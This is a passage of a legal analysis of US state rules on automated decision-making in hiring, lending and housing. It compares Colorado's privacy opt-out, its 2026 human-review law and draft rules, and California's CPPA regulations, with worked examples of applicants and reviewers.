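A tenant applies for a flat to a large property company, whose software scores her using her application form and the company's own records of her rent payments in another of its buildings. She is acting for herself and her household, the right covers decisions about housing, and the landlord is not a bank. If nobody properly considers her application, she can opt out and the company must comply.

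The right to opt out has limits. The Act applies only to businesses that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers a year, or at least 25,000 if they also profit from selling personal data. A landlord with a few hundred flats will normally fall below both thresholds. If a larger landlord buys a report from a tenant-screening agency instead of using its own records, the credit-report exclusion may apply, because it also covers data about a person's character, general reputation and mode of living. And if a leasing agent gives real thought to an applicant's score, the landlord can refuse the opt-out and send an explanation.

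The Act doesn't restrict a business from taking steps that a consumer requests before entering into a contract, and a landlord might also argue that scoring an application is such a step. That reading seems too broad, since nearly every decision on the list starts with an application, and the opt-out would then protect almost nobody. The landlord would also have the burden of showing that the scoring was necessary, reasonable and proportionate for that purpose.

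The right doesn't cover several other groups on the list either. The Act excludes health information that hospitals, health insurers and similar bodies hold under federal privacy law. It also excludes data that state and local governments use lawfully for noncommercial purposes. The regulations count delivering services and benefits as a noncommercial purpose, so a person can't opt out when a public agency's system scores their benefit claim. State universities and the courts have exclusions as well, as do public utilities for most customer data. Insurers will often count as financial institutions under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which are also excluded.

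In practice, Colorado's right to opt out of profiling covers people dealing with large private companies outside finance, mainly over housing, some private education and "essential goods or services", which the statute doesn't define. It is useful when a company decides without a person really considering the file, but people still have to notice the opt-out link in time. Businesses must record each opt-out request and their response, so they have the data to count how often people use the right.

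### What the 2024 AI Act would have added

The Colorado General Assembly's next attempt, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), protected a much wider group of people because it defined a consumer as any Colorado resident, including a job applicant. The Act covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. It also covered decisions about the cost or terms of a service, which the Privacy Act's definition doesn't mention.

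Before such a decision, the deployer would have had to tell the person that it was using the system, what the system was for and what kind of decision was involved. It would also have had to give information, "if applicable", about the right to opt out under the Privacy Act. The 2024 Act would not have given that right to anyone new. A tenant dealing with a large landlord would have been told about it, but a job applicant, who had no right to opt out, would have received only the rest of the notice.

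The law's more important addition was a set of rights for people who received an adverse decision. They would have learned the principal reasons, including how far the AI system had contributed and what data it had used. They could have corrected that data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. The rejected job applicant would have gained a lot from this, because the appeal concerned the job itself, unlike the Privacy Act's appeal, and didn't depend on whether a recruiter had glanced at her file. "Technically feasible" is an odd condition for human review, though, since a person can nearly always reread an application, and the usual obstacle is cost.

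According to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firm commentary, Colorado enacted a replacement for the Act before the Act's main duties took effect. They were due to start on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 Colorado postponed them until June 2026. In April 2026 an AI developer challenged the Act as unconstitutional, and the federal government intervened on the developer's side. The parties then agreed to pause enforcement temporarily, and the court approved. In May the governor signed SB 26-189, which repeals the 2024 provisions and replaces them with new ones.

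Colorado's repeal of the 2024 Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, the date that the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* also gives for the new law. The 2024 Act was due to start about six months earlier, so its duties may technically have been in force since June, although the pause in enforcement removed most of the pressure to follow them. A company that assumes the Act never applied is taking a small legal risk, but an applicant who tried to rely on its appeal right this autumn could expect little help from the state.

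The new law's notices don't have to mention the Privacy Act opt-out, so the duty to tell people about it still comes from the privacy regulations. These require the privacy notice to explain which decisions involve profiling, how the logic works, whether the system has been evaluated for accuracy, fairness or bias and with what result, and how to opt out. Applicants will see this information before applying only if they open the privacy notice.

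### Virginia, Connecticut and Minnesota

The Mondaq article traces Colorado's opt-out to Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act of 2021 and reports that most comprehensive state privacy laws since then include a right to object to profiling used in significant decisions. It says the idea was borrowed from the GDPR. The states mainly adopted the GDPR's description of the decisions, without its requirement that the organisation first find a lawful ground.

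Connecticut's privacy law used to exclude every financial institution subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, as Colorado's does. A 2025 law, SB 1295, replaced that with an exclusion only for data that the federal Act covers, according to Orrick's *Where is the GLBA Entity-Level Exemption?* (2025). But SB 1295 also separately exempted banks, credit unions, insurers and some others, so someone who applies to a Connecticut bank for a loan generally still has no opt-out. Lenders without such an exemption are now subject to the privacy law, but this probably does little for their borrowers. The income, debts and payment history on a loan application are the kind of information the federal Act protects, so the data most likely to decide the loan stays outside the opt-out.

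Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act of 2024 goes further by letting people question the result of profiling as well as opt out of it. A tenant in Minnesota can wait for a refusal and then challenge it, even if she never saw the opt-out link, whereas in Colorado she has to object before she knows how the software will assess her.

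## Colorado's 2026 law on human review after an adverse decision

From 1 January 2027, people in Colorado will be able to ask for human review after software has helped a company refuse them a job, a loan or a home. The right comes from Senate Bill 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI Act.

The bill passed quickly and with little opposition. It was introduced on 1 May, and the Senate approved it 34 to 1 on 7 May and the House 57 to 6 on 9 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026).

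The law left many details to the attorney general, whose office, the Department of Law, published draft rules on 11 August and an interim draft on 6 October. The department adopted the rules on 19 November, and they become final 20 days after publication, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Human review is covered in rule 7.7 of the August draft and rule 8.7 of the October draft. The August draft shows in detail how the department expected a review to work, but it was a proposal, and the wording of the adopted rule may differ.

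The new law covers the two largest groups excluded from the privacy law's opt-out. It counts employees and Colorado job applicants as consumers, and it has no general exemption for banks. From January, the borrower who scored 670 against a cut-off of 680 will be able to ask a bank in Colorado for a review that federal law doesn't entitle her to.

The law still gives other people little or no protection. It covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and it excludes fraud-prevention technology, so drivers like those who sued Uber in Amsterdam would probably be excluded on both grounds. Insurers that follow a separate Colorado statute on algorithms automatically count as complying in their insurance business. Most hospitals and health insurers are exempt except when they act as employers.

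The law lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but in its cover letter to the October draft, the department said the law does not apply to state and local governments and only encouraged them to comply voluntarily, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). If a county agency uses software to deny a benefit claim, this law therefore gives the claimant no right to a review.

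### From the notice to the disclosure

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gives the example of an employer whose software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Before using the software, the employer must clearly tell applicants that it will do so and how to get more information. A prominent link near the application form is enough. The employer doesn't have to explain how the tool works or offer another way to apply, so an applicant who objects can only decide not to apply.

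The other 77 applicants have received an adverse outcome, which includes any denial, termination or material reduction. An offer on worse terms also counts, but only if the terms are materially worse than those offered to similar people and are likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. In another August example, a landlord asks a tenant for a $2,500 deposit after charging others between $1,500 and $2,500 for a flat of the same size. Under the draft, this is an adverse outcome. The tenant is unlikely to know what her neighbours paid, so she depends on the landlord to recognise the adverse outcome and tell her.

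The company then has 30 days to send a disclosure. The disclosure must describe the decision and the software's role in it, explain the person's rights, and give a simple way to find out the tool's name, its developer, and the kinds and sources of data it used. The repealed 2024 Act also required the reasons for the decision, but the 2026 law doesn't expressly require them.

The August draft put them back. A company would have to give the principal reasons for its decision, and citing "internal standards" would not be enough. If it relied on a score, it would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. A company that could not explain how the tool influenced the decision would break the rule, so it could not safely buy a tool that none of its staff understood.

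Even so, "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough under the draft. The borrower learns which factors to look at, but not how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which the CJEU suggested disclosing. A lender can combine this disclosure with its federal notice of refusal if it adds the information that federal law does not require, including the right to a review.

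### Correcting the data

After an adverse outcome, a person can ask for the data behind the decision and correct anything factually wrong. The statute excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction. For example, a borrower can dispute a false record of a missed payment, but she can't demand a higher score on the grounds that she considers herself reliable.

Under the August draft, if a company got the data from someone else and had no documents to support it, the person's word would be enough to establish the mistake. The company would then have to make the decision again with the corrected data and send her the result. This is better than a right only to correct the file, which could leave the refusal in place.

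Correcting inaccurate data does not help a borrower who did miss payments while she was ill. She needs someone who can take the illness into account.

### What the reviewer has to do

Section 6-1-1701(15) of the statute defines meaningful human review. The company chooses the reviewer, who must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, so an assistant who can only pass complaints to the hiring manager doesn't qualify.

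A junior recruiter who is allowed to overturn her manager's rejection of an applicant may still find it too risky to do so. The August draft rules therefore required, "whenever feasible", a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. They also required the company to protect reviewers from retaliation and from pressure by senior management. The statute contains none of these requirements. The October draft changed the standards for reviewers, according to Mondaq's *Revised Draft Rules For The Colorado ADMT Act And Conversational AI Act* (2026), so the adopted protections may be different.

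The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available. The statute doesn't define primary evidence, but for a job it presumably means the application, test answers and any references, not the score the software calculated from them. Colorado's privacy regulations are looser, since an employee who considers only the score can count as involved. The August draft also required a request form on which people could explain their case and add evidence, such as a letter from the borrower's hospital.

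The reviewer must be trained. In the August draft, the training covered accurate and objective decision-making, the information the tool uses, and enough of the subject for the reviewer to recognise when more evidence would help.

The reviewer must also have access to enough information to understand what the tool is for, its material limitations, the categories of data it takes in and the principal factors behind its output. Much of this comes from the developer, which must give deployers documentation but can withhold trade secrets. If the documentation warns that a CV-screening tool misreads career breaks, for example, the reviewer knows to look again at an applicant who took two years off. The statute requires only that she have access to this information, so she may never read it.

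Finally, the reviewer must not "default to the system output". This is the hardest part to prove, because a reviewer who agrees with the software may have deferred to it or may have examined the case and reached the same conclusion. Under the August draft, a full reversal was a sign that the review was meaningful, but this doesn't help when the reviewer upholds the decision.

To judge the cases in which the reviewer agreed, someone would need a record of what she did. The August draft required the company to keep:

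- her identity, authority and training
- timestamps
- the primary evidence available to her, including anything the person sent
- her access to information about the tool
- whether she approved, modified or overrode the output
- her written justification.

Timestamps would show if a reviewer closed forty files in ten minutes. The list of evidence is weaker than it looks, because it shows what was available to the reviewer, not what she opened. The written justification is probably the best evidence of the six. The company's reply to the applicant would have to give reasons specific to the evidence, not just the tool's general logic. "Score below the threshold" would not be enough. A reply such as "Your letter explains the gap in 2023, but the job requires a forklift licence and you don't have one" would show that someone had read the letter.

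A reviewer can still write a good justification for a conclusion she took straight from the software. Her justification would be more convincing if she had recorded a provisional view before seeing the score, but neither the statute nor the August draft requires that. An individual file can't show whether she can disagree with the software when she should. Planting known errors and auditing a sample of past reviews, both described earlier, would test this.

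### Three reviews in the August draft

The August draft defined a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome, and it required the reviewer to choose a type of review that could do so. If the tool seemed to have malfunctioned, the reviewer could have it corrected and run again. If the tool lacked important information, or the case was unusual, the reviewer would normally look at new evidence. The draft also prohibited using ADMT to assist in the review, which is hard to reconcile with rerunning the corrected tool.

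In the first worked example, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because its software predicts that she won't pay. Her record includes alleged breaches of the rental agreement, but earlier investigations had found her not at fault for some of them. The software never had that information, so running it again would not help, and the reviewer has to consider the evidence that cleared her.

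In the second example, the tenant's data is correct and she has always paid on time, so the reviewer suspects that the software is faulty and has to examine it. If the company can't repair the software, the reviewer must make a new decision based on the tenant's evidence.

In the third example, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the till. The software refuses her, she asks for a review, and the reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that her credit score was too low. The review ends without anyone examining the underlying evidence.

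The review in the store card example comes close to rubber-stamping, because the reviewer checks only that the software applied the store's cut-off, which the shopper had no reason to doubt. Such a review is also hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires every reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence. The draft might still help a shopper who wrote that her score reflected an illness that was now over, since that would be an unusual circumstance supported by new evidence. But the quality of her review would depend on whether she knew what to write.

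### When a company can refuse a review

The statute requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed seven factors to weigh: the type of review, the size of the harm, whether it can be reversed, how useful the primary evidence would be, the company's size and capacity, the cost and technical feasibility, and whether qualified reviewers are available. No single factor was decisive, and the company had to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable.

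The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the harm was a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". It treated housing as such a need. The company could rebut the presumption by showing that a review was technically or financially impossible, or that a review could not change the outcome. Often nobody can know whether a review would change the outcome until someone has done it, which makes the last ground circular.

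National Law Review reports that the adopted rules keep the burden of proof on the company and still list harm, cost, technical feasibility and qualified staff among the relevant factors. The burden matters because an applicant cannot know what a review would cost the employer.

Reviews would probably take less staff time than employers fear, as long as only some rejected applicants ask for one. The British company with 10,000 applications for 100 places rejects 9,900 people. If one in twenty asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, one recruiter would need about 124 hours, or roughly three working weeks. Reading every application once would take 21 weeks. A company that size could hardly call three weeks unreasonable, though harder cases would take longer and a larger share of people might ask as the right became better known.

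Time is a more serious problem for job applicants. The August draft allowed 30 days for the disclosure and another 45 for the review, so an applicant could wait two and a half months after the rejection for an answer, even if she requested a review the day she received the disclosure. The draft required the company to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". A landlord can let a tenant stay for a few more weeks, but an employer is unlikely to keep a job open for 77 rejected candidates.

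### Why approving each output doesn't avoid the law

All these duties apply only if the software "materially influences" a decision. Under the statute, its output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people, recommending a result or narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

This test does not depend on who makes the final decision. If a hiring manager approves every rejection that the software recommends, each recommendation is still a factor in the decision and still affects the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, concludes that the law has no categorical exception for human review, even when a person checks each output.

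Colorado thus avoids the incentive that Article 22 of the GDPR gives employers to add a hurried human decision. The law would cover all the candidates seen by the ICO's hiring manager if her dashboard affected the results, whether or not she had properly considered them, and any who were rejected could ask for a review.

The law excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. This exclusion applies to a program that puts CVs into a common format, but not to one that ranks applicants by suitability. Summaries are less clear, because a program that condenses a ten-page application into one paragraph produces no score but may determine the outcome if it leaves out the applicant's strongest qualification.

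An employer knows much better than an applicant whether its manager relied on a score. The August draft addressed this by presuming material influence in some cases and letting the company rebut the presumption. The draft offered two possible standards for material influence, and Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) describes the presumption common to both. It applied if three conditions were met: the tool ranked, scored or classified the person, set a threshold or limited the options; the decision-maker saw the output or received information the tool had screened; and the output matched the outcome. A recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list after looking at it would trigger the presumption, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*.

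The October draft adopted the second standard, kept the presumption and moved it to rule 6.1. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed that standard. He reports that a company could now rebut the presumption by showing that it applied a hard cut-off consistently, that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information, or that other evidence from the time contradicted the presumption.

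The ground about cut-offs should be read narrowly. An employer that rejects everyone without a nursing licence is applying its own rule to a fact. A bank that refuses everyone who scores below 680 is also applying a rule consistently, but to a model's prediction. If applying a rule consistently to a prediction were enough to rebut the presumption, the most automated refusals could fall outside the law, even though the statute lists scoring as one of the ways an output affects a decision.

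Under the adopted rules, an output may materially influence a decision if the decision-maker reviews it, if it filters, organises or narrows the information considered, or if it makes the decision without meaningful human involvement (Barnes & Thornburg, *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers*, 2026). The firm's summary doesn't mention whether the output must also match the outcome. It gives the example of a manager who receives several hundred ranked applications and mainly interviews the people near the top. The ranking may have materially influenced the result even though she chose whom to hire.

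Business groups had asked for a much higher threshold. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, pointed to California, whose rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The October draft moved closer to California's test, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written the day after Colorado adopted its rules, describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different.

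### Correlation, cost and consistency

Crenshaw argues that the October presumption rests on mistaking correlation for causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds. He is right as a point of logic, since a match between the two is weak evidence of influence. If the software and a recruiter each independently reject 80% of applicants, the software will by chance alone have rejected 80 of every 100 people the recruiter turns down.

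But the presumption also requires that the recruiter saw the output or worked from information the tool had screened. The company can rebut the presumption with an assessment the recruiter wrote before she saw the score. Crenshaw worries that the presumption removes the incentive to have human reviewers, but it seems more likely to encourage employers to have people judge applications before they see the score. An employer that values their independent judgment should want that anyway. A company that fails to rebut the presumption only has to give the applicant a notice, a disclosure and, if she asks, a review.

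His complaint that the human review rule is too prescriptive is only partly convincing. The statute's definition requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, understand the tool and not default to its output, but he describes the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. His complaint is stronger if the later drafts kept the August requirements about independence and retaliation, because the statute doesn't mention either.

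The Chamber also objected that the department had not published an estimate of the cost to businesses, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. At the October hearing, technology and banking groups complained about the short preparation time and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The complaint about time is reasonable, because companies have only about six weeks between the adoption of the rules and 1 January. In October the department replied that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but that statement doesn't bind him.

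For lenders, human review can conflict with fair-lending law, which forbids discrimination on grounds such as race or sex. Suppose two applicants each score 670 against a cut-off of 680. One asks for a review, explains her illness and gets the loan, while the other doesn't know that she can ask. If the people who ask, or whom reviewers believe, come mostly from one racial group, the bank will have to defend a racial disparity in its lending that the cut-off alone did not produce. It can reduce this risk by writing down in advance which circumstances justify an exception and by checking the results across groups. But the more precisely it defines the exceptions, the less room the reviewer has to consider a circumstance that nobody anticipated. In the August store card example, the reviewer can confirm the cut-off, which avoids the problem but makes the review nearly pointless.

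By contrast, three consumer groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, urged the department to strengthen the rules. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified at the hearing. The Uber case is a good argument for detailed rules, because the company's written protocols did not prove that its reviewers had followed them. A rule that required only that reviewers have training and authority would encourage companies to produce similar documents, which wouldn't prove how reviews were done.

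### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law. A job applicant whose request for a review is ignored can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under it. She keeps any claim under other laws, such as those against discrimination. If a court finds unlawful discrimination, it divides the fault between the developer and the deployer, and neither can generally use a contract to shift its share to the other.

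If the attorney general thinks a company can cure a violation, he must first notify the company and give it 60 days to do so. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The right to cure expires at the start of 2030. The cure period works well enough for a missing notice or a broken web link, which the company can fix for everyone. It helps a rejected applicant less, because by the time she gets a review after the cure period, someone else may have held the job for months.

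The legislature also gave the department only $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department has other consumer protection staff, but with so small an increase it will probably rely on complaints and a few prominent cases. From January 2028, the department must report each year how many actions it has filed and how many companies failed to fix violations in time.

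For now, the attorney general can't enforce the law. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued in April 2026 to stop the earlier AI Act, in a case now called *xAI v. Weiser*. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask the federal court to block the new law and, if necessary, to amend its complaint. Counting from 19 November, the deadline is 17 December. The attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. As of 27 November, it was not certain that xAI would make the request.

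An amended complaint would have to address a rather different law. The 2024 Act imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems (Byte Back, 2026). The 2026 law mainly requires companies to inform people, correct their data and reconsider decisions, so arguments against the old duty may not apply.

The law still takes effect on 1 January and applies to decisions made from that date. If a landlord turns down a tenant on 5 January, she can ask for a review, and the landlord must offer one if it is commercially reasonable. If the landlord ignores her, the attorney general may have to wait for the court before acting.

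The federal government intervened on xAI's side against the 2024 Act, and a ruling against the state could block the new law even if Congress passes nothing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, can't override a state statute because it is voluntary. It covers internal safety controls, outside evaluation and board oversight for the most advanced models, and gives a rejected applicant no right to a review. Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) contrasts this self-regulation with Colorado's enforceable rules for particular decisions.

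## California's opt-out and the human appeal that can replace it

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law. They apply only when software largely replaces a person in making the decision, so, like Article 22 of the GDPR, they don't cover decisions in which someone takes a real part. Where the rules apply, people can opt out in advance unless the business lets them appeal to a human afterwards or relies on one of two other exceptions.

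The rules are in the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), the state's privacy regulator, wrote them under Proposition 24, which California voters approved in 2020.

### Businesses and decisions covered

The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to a for-profit company that does business in the state if it has annual revenue above roughly $26 million (the figure rises with inflation), if it buys, sells or shares the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The Act doesn't cover public agencies, so it gives no rights to someone refused a public benefit.

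California calls a consequential decision a "significant decision" and defines it as one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare. Insurance isn't on the list. Work includes hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal. Unlike most state privacy laws, California's protects job applicants and employees. It also covers independent contracting, so a driver may have rights in California if a ride-hailing company closes their account, though Colorado's new law would probably exclude the driver.

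In California's rules, ADMT means any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Even a spreadsheet counts if it does that. Software that rejects everyone who fails a "kill question" probably counts too, although the ICO doesn't treat such a rejection as an automated decision.

### Most borrowers fall outside the rules

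Financial and lending services come first on California's list. National Law Review gives credit scoring as an example of a basic, rule-based tool that can be ADMT if nobody meaningfully reviews the result. But the regulations can't cover more than the Act does, and the Act exempts personal data subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That generally includes the information a consumer gives a lender to get a loan. The California Act also exempts the use of credit reports to the extent that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates it.

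Colorado's privacy law exempts whole banks, but California's exempts only certain data, so a California bank still has to follow the rules when it hires a cashier. This hardly helps the borrower who scored 670 against a cut-off of 680, because her application and credit report are both exempt. The bank can refuse her automatically without offering an opt-out or an appeal.

A self-employed plumber who wants a business loan for a van may be able to opt out, because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act protects only people who get financial services for personal, family or household purposes. But he could not opt out to the extent the lender relied on his personal credit report.

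### The test of human involvement

Software "substantially replaces" human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's part to count as involvement, the CPPA requires the reviewer to:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
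- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the software is not ADMT for that decision, and the business doesn't have to give the applicant notice, an opt-out or an explanation under these rules. A junior recruiter who reads every file but can't overturn the software's rejections doesn't meet the third requirement, and a manager with full authority who looks only at the score doesn't meet the second.

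The second requirement is stricter than Colorado's privacy regulations, under which an employee can count as involved after considering the score alone. But it doesn't require the reviewer to form her own view before she sees the score, or ever to disagree with it. If a recruiter can see each candidate's low score while she reads the application, and agrees with the score every time, her employer can say that she analysed both the score and the application. Colorado's 2026 law would still cover those candidates, because its threshold is whether the output influenced the result.

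Any notice is due by the time the employer collects the data, so the employer has to predict how its staff will behave, as in Colorado. If its managers might only glance at some files, as the ICO's hiring manager did, it would be wise to send everyone a notice.

### How the definition narrowed

The CPPA originally planned to cover much more. Its first draft dates from November 2023, according to Sourcepoint, a privacy software company. The March 2024 version also applied to extensive profiling and to training ADMT, according to a CPPA fact sheet. In November 2024, the CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) still included technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, meaning that its output was a key factor in a person's decision. This would have covered a recruiter who read every application but relied heavily on the score.

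Business groups objected to the draft, and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that it exceeded the agency's authority and conflicted with exemptions in the statute (CalChamber, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom also lobbied over the rules, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In May 2025 the agency narrowed its definition of automated decision-making technology to technology that replaces human decision-making, and it removed the definition of artificial intelligence (Charfoos, Reed and Favagehi, 2025, *CPPA Proposes Amendments to Draft Regulations on ADMTs*).

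Neither side was satisfied. EPIC (2025) said the new definition left out tools that assist a human decision without fully replacing it, and so ignored people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. A comment summarised in the CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* complained that the rules still seemed to cover decades-old business tools, including hiring platforms and software that calculates routine bonuses, and that voters had not intended this. The agency made no further changes, and its board approved the rules 5–0 in July 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

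EPIC's objection is the stronger of the two. The test covers what the reviewer looked at and what she was allowed to do, but automation bias can affect a reviewer who has all the information and authority she needs. The claim that the agency lacked authority for a wider rule is doubtful. The statutory mandate, as quoted in an early CPPA draft, refers to "automated decisionmaking technology, including profiling" and doesn't mention whether a person reviews the result. The complaint about bonuses is weaker than it seems, because software that sets pay has its own exception from the opt-out.

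### Notice, opt-out and explanation

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must give people a prominent notice by the time it collects their data. The notice must name the specific decision; "to make a significant decision" is too general. It must also explain which kinds of data affect the output, how the business uses the output, and what people do in the process if their role doesn't qualify as human involvement. For example, if a manager merely confirms rejections, the employer must tell applicants this.

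The notice must also explain how the business will decide about people who opt out, so an applicant can compare the two processes before choosing. Colorado's privacy regulations don't require this explanation. California forbids retaliation against people who opt out, but it doesn't require the alternative process to be fast or good.

A business must make opting out easy and offer at least two ways to do it. If it deals with people online, it must link to an opt-out form from the notice. It can't require people to open an account or go through formal identity verification first. A worker can give someone else, such as a union, signed permission to opt out for them. If the request arrives before the business has run the software on that person, the business must not run it. If the request arrives later, the business must stop within 15 business days. The rules don't require it to reopen a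 decision it has already made, such as a rejection.

After the decision, she can ask for an explanation of the software's logic, its output about her and how the business used it. In May 2025 the CPPA added the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling to the materials it relied on, according to its *Notice of Modifications to Proposed Text* (2025). California's right is weaker than the European one in that the business can leave out trade secrets without first showing them to a regulator or court.

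### The three exceptions

A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it meets the conditions of one of these exceptions. The notice and the explanation remain.

| Exception | Decisions | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Human appeal | Any significant decision | A reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision considers the person's appeal |
| Hiring and admission | Hiring, and admission to academic or vocational programmes | The business uses the ADMT solely to assess ability to perform at work or in the programme; it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate |
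| Work and pay | Assigning work and setting pay | The business uses the ADMT solely to assign work or set pay; it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate |

The person reviewing an appeal must meet much the same requirements as someone whose involvement would have kept the software outside the rules. The reviewer must understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and be able to change the decision, and must also consider anything the person appealing sends in support. The appeal must take few steps. A Californian business that uses the appeal to replace the opt-out must offer it to everyone, whereas Colorado lets a company refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable.

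The exception doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of whoever chose the software or set the cut-off, and it doesn't require written reasons. An employer could appoint the manager who bought the tool as the reviewer, and she could answer an appeal in one line.

The other two exceptions involve no human and depend on the word "solely" and on whether the software works. An employer would probably lose the exception if its hiring tool scored applicants' ability and also predicted how soon they would leave, because an interest in other jobs is not "performance at work" under the regulations. An employer may also lose it by using a "kill question" about the right to work, which has nothing to do with ability.

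The requirement that the tool "works for the business's purpose" is vaguer. The exception doesn't specify a test or a minimum accuracy, or require anyone outside the company to check the tool. The employer first decides whether its tool qualifies, and that decision will probably go unchecked unless there is an investigation.

The work and pay exception could cover software that sets a driver's pay for each trip. The driver could still ask for an explanation, but a business that has used the software on them more than four times in a year can answer with a summary.

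For decisions about promotion, dismissal, housing and healthcare, a business can refuse an opt-out only if it offers a human appeal. If a large landlord's software turns down a tenant with no real human involvement, the tenant should therefore have had either an opt-out or an appeal, though a job applicant in the same position may have neither.

### A rejected applicant in California

A graduate in Fresno applies to a large retailer for a trainee job and takes an online assessment. Her score falls below the cut-off, and the software rejects her that night before any recruiter has seen her answers, so no human was involved in the decision. Her options now depend on a notice that she may have clicked past two weeks earlier.

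If the notice offered an opt-out, she is too late to use it for this job. If it offered an appeal, she can write that her connection failed halfway through the assessment, and a reviewer has to consider that. The retailer can verify who she is before it considers the appeal, but it has to respond within 45 days of her request, or 90 if it explains why it needs longer. It may have filled the job by then.

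She also has to remember that she can appeal, because California's ADMT rules require no notice after an adverse outcome. Colorado will require a disclosure then. If she first asks how the software scored her, so that she knows what to argue, the retailer has just as long to answer that request.

If the notice named the hiring exception, she has no appeal. She can ask for the explanation and check it for signs that the exception doesn't apply, such as a prediction of how long she would stay. She can then file a sworn complaint with the CPPA, but the Act doesn't let her sue over it.

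Many employers will probably choose the hiring exception, because it requires neither a manual process nor a reviewer. Applicants may therefore be offered fewer appeals than a summary of the regulations would suggest. The human appeal exception is safer for an employer that isn't sure its tool works, because it doesn't depend on proving that the tool works.

### Whether an appeal is a fair exchange

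The argument for replacing the opt-out with an appeal is that people can appeal once they know they need to. Suppose software assesses 1,000 applicants and wrongly rejects 50. If 2% of applicants opt out without knowing how they would score, about one of the 50 avoids a wrongful rejection by the software. If 10 of the 50 appeal instead and the reviewer corrects half of those cases, five get a different result.

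These numbers are invented, but the comparison holds more generally. Appeals correct more wrongful rejections than an opt-out would prevent if the share of wrongly rejected people who appeal, multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed, is larger than the share of people who would have opted out. This assumes that the manual process would have correctly judged the people who opted out. Appeals could easily do worse than the opt-out if applicants don't remember the notice or if reviewers nearly always agree with the software.

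Even when the appeal succeeds, the other 45 people in the example are still wrongly refused by the software, and most of them never appeal. The appeal exception doesn't require the retailer to check their files for similar mistakes when a reviewer finds a fault in the software.

An opt-out is also much better than an appeal for people who have good reason to distrust a tool beforehand. One example in the regulations is software that evaluates job applicants' vocal intonation, facial expressions and gestures. An applicant with a speech impairment can guess that such a tool will misread her. She can avoid it by opting out, but if she can only appeal, she has to be rejected first and then explain why the tool was wrong, perhaps after the employer has hired someone else.

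California lets the business choose whether to offer an opt-out or a human appeal, and the business will consider its own costs before the applicant's chances. The state could have let each applicant choose instead, but that would cost businesses more, because they would need a manual process for some applicants and reviewers for others.

### AI in dismissals

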